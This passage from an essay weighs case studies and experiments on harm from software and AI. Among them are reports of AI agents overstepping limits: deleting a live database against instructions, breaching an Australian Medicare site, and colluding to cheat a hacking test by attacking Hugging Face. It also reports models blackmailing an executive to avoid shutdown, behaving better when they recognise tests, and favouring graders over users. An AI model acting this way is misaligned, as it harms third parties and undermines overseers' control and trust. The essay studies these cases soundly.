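The deaths are harder to attribute to Horizon. Families of 13 people, six of them former postmasters, say that their relatives killed themselves because Horizon had shown a false shortfall. The inquiry lacked the medical evidence to decide whether this was true, and the law barred it from determining civil liability. Williams wrote that he could not make a definitive finding about all 13 deaths but did not rule out a causal connection "as a real possibility". At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because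 of their experiences with Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it.

The convictions do not depend on that uncertain link, because prosecutors used Horizon's figures as evidence in court. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. But some shortfalls were real and came from mistakes by postmasters or their staff, so a shortfall in Horizon's records does not by itself show that the software was at fault in that branch.

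Almost anyone would count wrongful imprisonment and bankruptcy as serious harms, and Horizon contributed to both although it had no body or goals. Horizon was not AI, so the case is not evidence of how often AI systems cause such harm.

### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Unlike Horizon, it had a body, in the sense that its software directly controlled a particle accelerator. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed three of them. Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

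The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter then spread out the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, the patient would receive a huge dose.

To prevent this, an earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to make the same checks.

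In March 1986 an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake. She moved the cursor back, changed the code to electrons, and continued. She was an experienced typist and finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software did not register the change. Her screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons.

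The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It often stopped for minor reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient was due to receive 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). He received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area, roughly 90 to 140 times the intended dose, and died five months later.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction and the machine overdosed another patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction at will.

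A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program stored a number in a single byte, which can only hold values from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned the number to 0. A value of 0 made the program skip its check of the turntable. The operator happened to press a button when the number was 0, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. Ariane 5 later failed also because a number was too large for its storage space.

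The older Therac-20 provides the most informative evidence. Its software contained the same editing error as the Therac-25's, but when the error occurred, protective circuits blew a fuse and the beam stayed off. Hospitals had regarded the blown fuses as a nuisance. This comparison comes close to showing what would have happened in Tyler if AECL had kept the old safeguards, which case reports can rarely do. It also supports Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system, since the same error was fatal only in the machine without those safeguards.

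### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The effects of a chatbot's conversations are harder to trace than the effects of a physical machine. *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents how he felt.

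The Raines' suit against OpenAI claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines also say that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post describing safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

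Nobody disputes that Adam died or that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 response to the suit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

The saved conversations provide an unusually complete record of what ChatGPT wrote, but they cannot show what Adam would have done if he had never used it, or if it had ended every conversation about suicide and given him a helpline number. OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is mostly relevant to the first case, because a person already at risk may still be alive a year later if nobody makes matters worse. The Raines' point about blocking is relevant to the second.

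No court had ruled on causation by August 2026, when the case was still in its preliminary stages. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court agreed in February to handle twelve cases against OpenAI together. The Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. In August the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

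Eight state attorneys general later sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their complaints, used the same outside lawyers and shared long identical passages. The complaints are therefore not eight independent pieces of evidence.

### 1.2 million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

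This figure is rough, because OpenAI used software to find the conversations and warned that they are rare enough to be hard to detect and measure. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may show these signs in many weeks.

The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People who are already planning suicide may turn to ChatGPT because it is available at any hour and they are ashamed to tell a friend. A crisis helpline would record a much higher share of suicidal callers, but that wouldn't show that helplines cause suicide.

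Many suicides would follow ChatGPT use by coincidence. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people kill themselves each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's weekly users killed themselves at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among them, or nearly 1,400 a week. Some of those people would have mentioned their plans to ChatGPT, so grieving families would find distressing conversations even if it had played no part in the deaths.

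But a large harm could be hidden in the same numbers. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 per cent, about 720 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase among 72,000 deaths. A reduction of the same size, saving about 720 lives a year, would also go unnoticed.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a comparison group. Suppose they follow 100,000 people who have shown signs of suicidal planning in conversations with a chatbot, and 300 of them attempt suicide within a month. That number means little until the researchers also follow 100,000 similar people who don't use a chatbot:

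| Attempts among 100,000 similar non-users | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|
| 200 | The chatbot may have led to 100 more attempts |
| 300 | The chatbot had no overall effect |
| 400 | The chatbot may have prevented 100 attempts |

Even the middle result could hide harm to some people if benefits to others cancelled it out. Finding similar people to compare is also difficult, because those who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier than those who don't, and loneliness could explain a difference in either direction. A company could avoid this problem by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing the two halves. That would measure the effect of the safeguard rather than of the chatbot as a whole, and it would raise the question of whether the company may withhold a safeguard it expects to save lives.

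OpenAI also reported that, in a test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, a new version of its GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower than 9 per cent. Multiplying 9 per cent by 1.2 million, which gives 108,000, could therefore greatly overstate how many people ChatGPT fails each week. A poor response also doesn't always lead to an injury.

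### A deleted database

Agents can cause losses without persuading anyone. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not get the data back, but he was able to recover it.

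When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model produces an account of its own mistake the same way it produces any other text, and people who have just deleted something important often say they panicked.

The agent could change the live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction in its input, which it could fail to follow. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep developers' test databases separate from live ones. This separation is similar to an interlock on a radiation machine, which blocks the dangerous action whatever the software does.

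Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, also concludes from several such incidents that an agent's tools determine whether its errors can do damage, while the underlying model determines how likely those errors are. In one of the incidents, an agent exposed hundreds of thousands of patients' records.

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, but the public did not hear of it until September. The agent's task was harmless. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine.

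Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got into non-public parts of the site, read some internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

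OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or deleted anything. The Australian government also said in September it had no evidence of access to personal information, though its investigation was continuing. On the evidence so far, the losses were the breach itself and the cost of dealing with it. Someone who doesn't count those losses as harm could still call the breach a hazard under Perset and Aranda's definitions, because a similar agent on a different server might have reached medical records.

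The breach is more useful as evidence about goals. People gave the agent the aim of finding figures on medical spending, but nobody told it to break into anything. It kept changing its approach as it met obstacles. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept no for an answer", which attributes a human attitude to the software, but the same behaviour described plainly would worry whoever runs the website just as much. The agent was goal-directed in the sense that a thermostat is, though it had far more ways to reach its target.

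The documents also show how slowly people found out:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
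| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

The agency received no warning for 83 days. If people did not notice the incident during that time, the off switch did not protect them. Albanese told reporters that the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable, and set up a taskforce to review the incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in

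The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research examined their behaviour in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had placed each agent in its own closed-off environment, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they were not supposed to have and used it to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating.

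OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators studied the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They concluded that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, and others for passwords or computing resources that the group could share.

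Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026) adds that the agents already had a way of cheating that worked on the test in general, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would disqualify them if the cheating was obvious. In Leveson's terms, their model of the process was wrong, and they attacked another company's computers partly to deal with an obstacle that did not exist.

These findings support part of the sceptic's argument. The agents wrote nothing to suggest hatred of Hugging Face, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their goal of scoring well came from the test OpenAI had set. Some agents ended their runs early to collect information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that such systems try above all to keep running.

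But the findings also undermine the claim that software that doesn't want anything is harmless. The agents took steps nobody asked for, because those steps seemed likely to improve their scores. Instrumental convergence also predicts this kind of search for passwords and computing resources. The case doesn't show how general that behaviour is, because most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the report calls "highly-persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent.

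METR took no payment for the investigation, but its evidence and scope were limited. OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 records of agents' activity, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and the agreement with the company restricted the investigators to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the intrusion had gone. According to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards since May, and the intrusion into the company's systems continued after 13 July. METR could not check whether the agents behaved differently in the weeks it did not see.

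The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what causes its behaviour. The written reasoning is better evidence than Replit's apology, because the agents wrote it before and during the attack and their next steps often followed from it, but it could still be incomplete.

### How many agents can act on the world

The sceptic might answer that a few agents with unusual access are weak evidence about AI in general. Stein measured how common such access is by studying 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function an agent can call, such as one that searches the internet or sends an email. All the tools in the study use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software.

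Stein sorts the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for concert tickets, and reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, transferring cryptocurrency or steering a drone. Stein estimated how much people use each kind from download figures available for about 42,500 of the tools.

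Action tools made up 27 per cent of use at the start of the period and 65 per cent 16 months later. Most of the shift came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. By early 2026, most of the tool use in Stein's data no longer fitted the passive model in Saba's proof.

Most of these actions are fairly ordinary. Software development accounts for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads, and most action tools are for tasks of medium importance, such as editing files. Financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. Stein also found that the share of new tool packages made with AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026, so a shortage of programmers may do less to slow the spread of new tools.

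Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because someone may download a tool and never use it, and companies build private tools that Stein could not count. Sorting tools by purpose can also understate what an agent can do with them. For example, the agent in the Medicare breach had a research task and got in through an interface meant for looking up statistics.

Stein says that being able to act is not a harm in itself. The figures measure exposure, as the number of cars on the road does. An error or a badly chosen goal is more likely to have effects outside a conversation when a system can act, but calculating a rate of harm from the figures would require knowing how often the actions go wrong. Stein adds that the risks from many agents acting at once, such as a run on a bank, remain mostly theoretical.

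### Counting incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm to find out how often it happens. The AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage, is the best known. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023.

That increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use, because use may have grown faster than incidents. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about 300 million in December 2024. If all AI use had grown at that pace, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half (1.56 ÷ 3 = 0.52), though total harm could still have grown. This is only an illustration, since the database covers many kinds of AI besides chatbots.

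The count also depends on what someone calls one incident. Horizon could be a single entry, about 1,000 if each conviction counts separately, or 10,000 if each person eligible for compensation does. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents but is usually described as one event.

For agents, companies may have a better denominator for calculating incident rates than any database does. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But the right denominator is the number of runs in which a break-in could have happened, and outsiders can't work that out from a press release. If the review had covered 2 billion runs and found 10 break-ins, the overall rate would be one in 200 million. If only 1 million of those runs had given an agent both internet access and a reason to look for restricted data, the rate among them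 would be one in 100,000.

### What goes unreported

Reports are also a biased sample of incidents. For an incident to enter a public record, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with the software and tell other people. Postmasters noticed Horizon's errors at once, but the Post Office denied the connection for years. Services Australia learned about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it. If a less careful company had been involved and had not searched its records, the breach might not appear in any database.

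Incident records can also make harm look more common than it is. Journalists report a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, but they usually don't report that a teenager called a helpline after a similar conversation. Once a kind of harm becomes well known, journalists and lawyers look for more examples, so the number of reports can rise even if the harm has not become more common.

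Comparing two databases gives an estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents from a certain year, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database then contains 15 per cent of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 15 per cent of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 1,000. Together the databases list 320 different incidents, so about 680 would be missing. The method assumes that the two databases are compiled independently. In practice they often draw on the same news stories, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low.

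According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Systematic logs would make incident records less dependent on news coverage, though companies would still decide what to monitor for.

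### What one case can prove

A single case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, however rare such cases are. Horizon contributed to wrongful imprisonment, which shows that software can contribute to serious harm without a body. The Therac-25 shows that software can kill without having goals.

A case is stronger evidence about causes when someone can reconstruct how the harm came about. The hospital physicist in Tyler could reproduce the Therac-25's fault on demand, and comparison with the Therac-20 showed what the safeguards missing from the Therac-25 would have done. In *Raine*, the decisive step took place in a person's mind, and even many such cases might not establish the cause as firmly.

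One case can also show that a safeguard isn't sufficient. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes did not protect his database, and OpenAI's separate environments did not keep its agents apart. A failure rate would still help engineers decide how much to spend on better safeguards.

The Hugging Face case shows that agents can attack an outside company to get a better test score. It is unclear from the case which conditions mattered most: the unusually persistent model, the missing safeguards, the mistaken belief about scoring, or the message board that let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others. Nobody can repeat the incident with a different scoring program to see whether the attack would still have happened, but researchers can vary such conditions one at a time in an experiment.

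## Controlled experiments with language models

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups at random and treat the groups the same except in one respect. Each group then has about the same share of lonely or trusting people, so a large enough difference afterwards must come from the treatment. Researchers can do much the same with a language model by running it many times and changing one part of its instructions.

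In some experiments, researchers tell a model to change people's minds, while in others they give it an ordinary task and look for effects that nobody asked for.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main design, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

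All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Who argued for the policy | Average shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
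|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still won. But when they held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

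False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Saba's proof that language models are harmless relies on their inability to tell what is true, but that inability would not have made these models much less persuasive.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

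The persuasive effects faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

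The researchers chose the aim in each experiment, and a gift to a children's charity is not a harm. But a fraudster could give a model a different aim, and the victim would carry out the action, as the donors did here. The experiments are therefore relevant to misuse and to the claim that harm requires a body, but they are not evidence about whether models have goals of their own.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

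Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss a policy, but people who use a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets may never raise one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

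- One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If answers follow a bell curve, the covert effect would move someone in the middle past about 1 per cent of other people, and the open one past about 14 per cent. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.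 The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, although the more sensitive three-question scale showed a small one.

Part of the explanation is that the covert arguments seldom reached anyone. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. Four in ten people never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged everyone to discuss economics. But even for people who did receive an argument, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

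The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people gave their opinions straight after it, while a covert argument might have been weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That figure is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to this subgroup. If changes in opinion about basic income fade as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did, most of the 21 points would disappear within a year.

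Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which could have increased the covert effect. They also kept the chatbot's instruction restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive, which could have reduced it. Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried covert persuasion might lose customers.

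About one person in 21 would need to have an open conversation with the chatbot to move a whole population by 1 point. Among 10 million voters, that shift amounts to 100,000 votes, which can matter. In the experiment, the chatbot pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so their shifts would partly cancel out, whereas a company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way.

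### Chatbots, loneliness and attachment

A chatbot may also change people in ways nobody intended. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for such effects in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, each with one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They compared the groups' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

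The paper's abstract reports no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions, although its discussion describes differences between text and voice. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition. This is a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned how people used the chatbot but not how long they spent on it. Lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

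Could a warmer chatbot make people more attached to it? Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal calculations of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Compared with people who used the colder versions, those who used the warmer ones:

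- felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale
- were more interested in AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points
- showed no discernible difference in emotional or social health

The warmer versions also lost much of their appeal, with people finding them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

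Over a month, the warmer versions did no detectable harm to emotional or social health. Someone who thinks it is bad in itself for people to increasingly need a product they enjoy less and less would still count this attachment as harm.

Flattery from a chatbot can affect people's other relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who talked with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about half a point less likely to repair a conflict than people who talked with a less flattering one. They were also about a point more certain that they were right, and half a point more likely to use the chatbot again. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, described in *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), people with more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact and returned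 to the chatbots more often. A company that judges its chatbot by return visits would therefore have a reason to keep the flattery, as the video site in the earlier example had a reason to keep its ranking program.

### Compared with using no chatbot

Trials that compare chatbots with other activities have had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The researchers found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but with only about 90 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect.

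A far larger trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, had more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports a sample of 12,365 and says participants found the conversations pleasant. People may therefore not notice this kind of harm while it is happening.

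In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked access to AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. A fall of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. There was no detectable change in general emotional state.

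Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so it was not obviously replacing a friend. Some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. ChatGPT made those conversations less necessary, though nobody designed it to prevent them. Such small losses resemble the gradual harms that incident databases miss.

Participants in both trials knew what they were being asked to do, a weakness that a drug trial can avoid with a placebo. Someone who has agreed to give up AI for two weeks may make a special effort to see friends. Zhao and colleagues found that the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, but only 76 per cent of the two-week group and 66 per cent of the one-day group answered that survey. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, the later result could be misleading.

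The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for the patient with chest pain. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot made no difference to loneliness compared with keeping a journal, but a student who used it instead of texting a person missed a benefit.

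### Novices in a biology laboratory

Experiments can also test whether AI could give beginners the skills to make a biological weapon, one of the most serious worries about misuse. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for skills used in virology. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

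Access to AI had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without.

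So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about 10 people with AI would have finished instead of 5, and a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference. The margin of error for the main result ranges from a success rate with AI that is about a quarter of the rate without it to one that is 2.6 times as high.

Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers did this combined analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

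The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests don't carry over directly to the laboratory. Models often gave people wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. But the models date from mid-2025, and those available in December 2026 are much more capable, so the trial can't show that a beginner with a current model would do no better.

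Even a reliable factor of 1.4 would not measure deaths, because the number of attacks also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get materials and whether anyone stops them. In this trial, as in the persuasion experiments, any harmful purpose would have to come from a person.

### A blackmail test with and without a goal

Other experiments test whether models act as if they had goals that nobody gave them. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers had 16 models handle email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, but nobody told it to threaten him.

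The researchers varied whether the company's new plans conflicted with the goal they had given the model, such as helping American industry, and whether the company was about to replace the model.

| Goal conflict? | Threat of replacement? | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent |
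| No | Yes | Many models still blackmailed him |
| Yes | No | In a similar scenario, every model leaked secret documents to a competitor at least sometimes |
| No | No | The models almost never did anything harmful |

The last row best shows that the conflict and the threat caused the behaviour, because the models almost never misbehaved once the researchers had removed both. The researchers gave the models a goal, a threat and a secret, and left them without good alternatives, but the models produced the blackmail themselves, as instrumental convergence predicts.

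The second row fits that explanation less well, because a model whose goal is not under threat has less reason to resist. The model, trained on human writing, may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since an affair and a five o'clock deadline are typical of thrillers. Which explanation is right would matter little to the executive if the model would do the same outside a test.

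Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The gap suggests that tests may understate the danger when models recognise them. But the researchers did not control what the model wrote about its situation, so something else may have influenced both what it wrote and whether it blackmailed the executive. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's researchers wrote that they knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

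Newer models misbehave far less in these scenarios. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. However, it also reported that the model often recognised artificial tests, and that the model misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising them. A rate of misbehaviour near zero could therefore mean that newer models are safer, that they are better at spotting a well-known test, or both.

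### Pleasing the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research avoided much of this problem. They changed a model's beliefs before testing it, so that nothing in the test itself had to look suspicious.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a grader scores a model's answers and high-scoring answers are made more likely. A model trained this way may do what users want, or it may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. In most situations both lead to the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the model's ordinary behaviour which it is doing.

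Suppose that researchers convince a model that graders reward one way of writing a loop in a program, and the model starts to write loops that way. It might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users like that style too. To separate these explanations, the researchers need a contrast:

1. They write documents stating that graders reward style A and that users prefer style B, and train one copy of the model on them.
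2. They train another copy on documents that state the reverse.
3. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and see which style each copy uses.

A copy that serves users will write B in the first case and A in the second, while a copy that seeks reward will do the opposite. This resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse on ice.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later the version, the more it sided with the grader against users or developers. The phrase "no goals of its own" is hard to apply to this case, because the tendency came from people's choices, including how to score the model, but nobody wanted a model that puts its score ahead of the people it works for.

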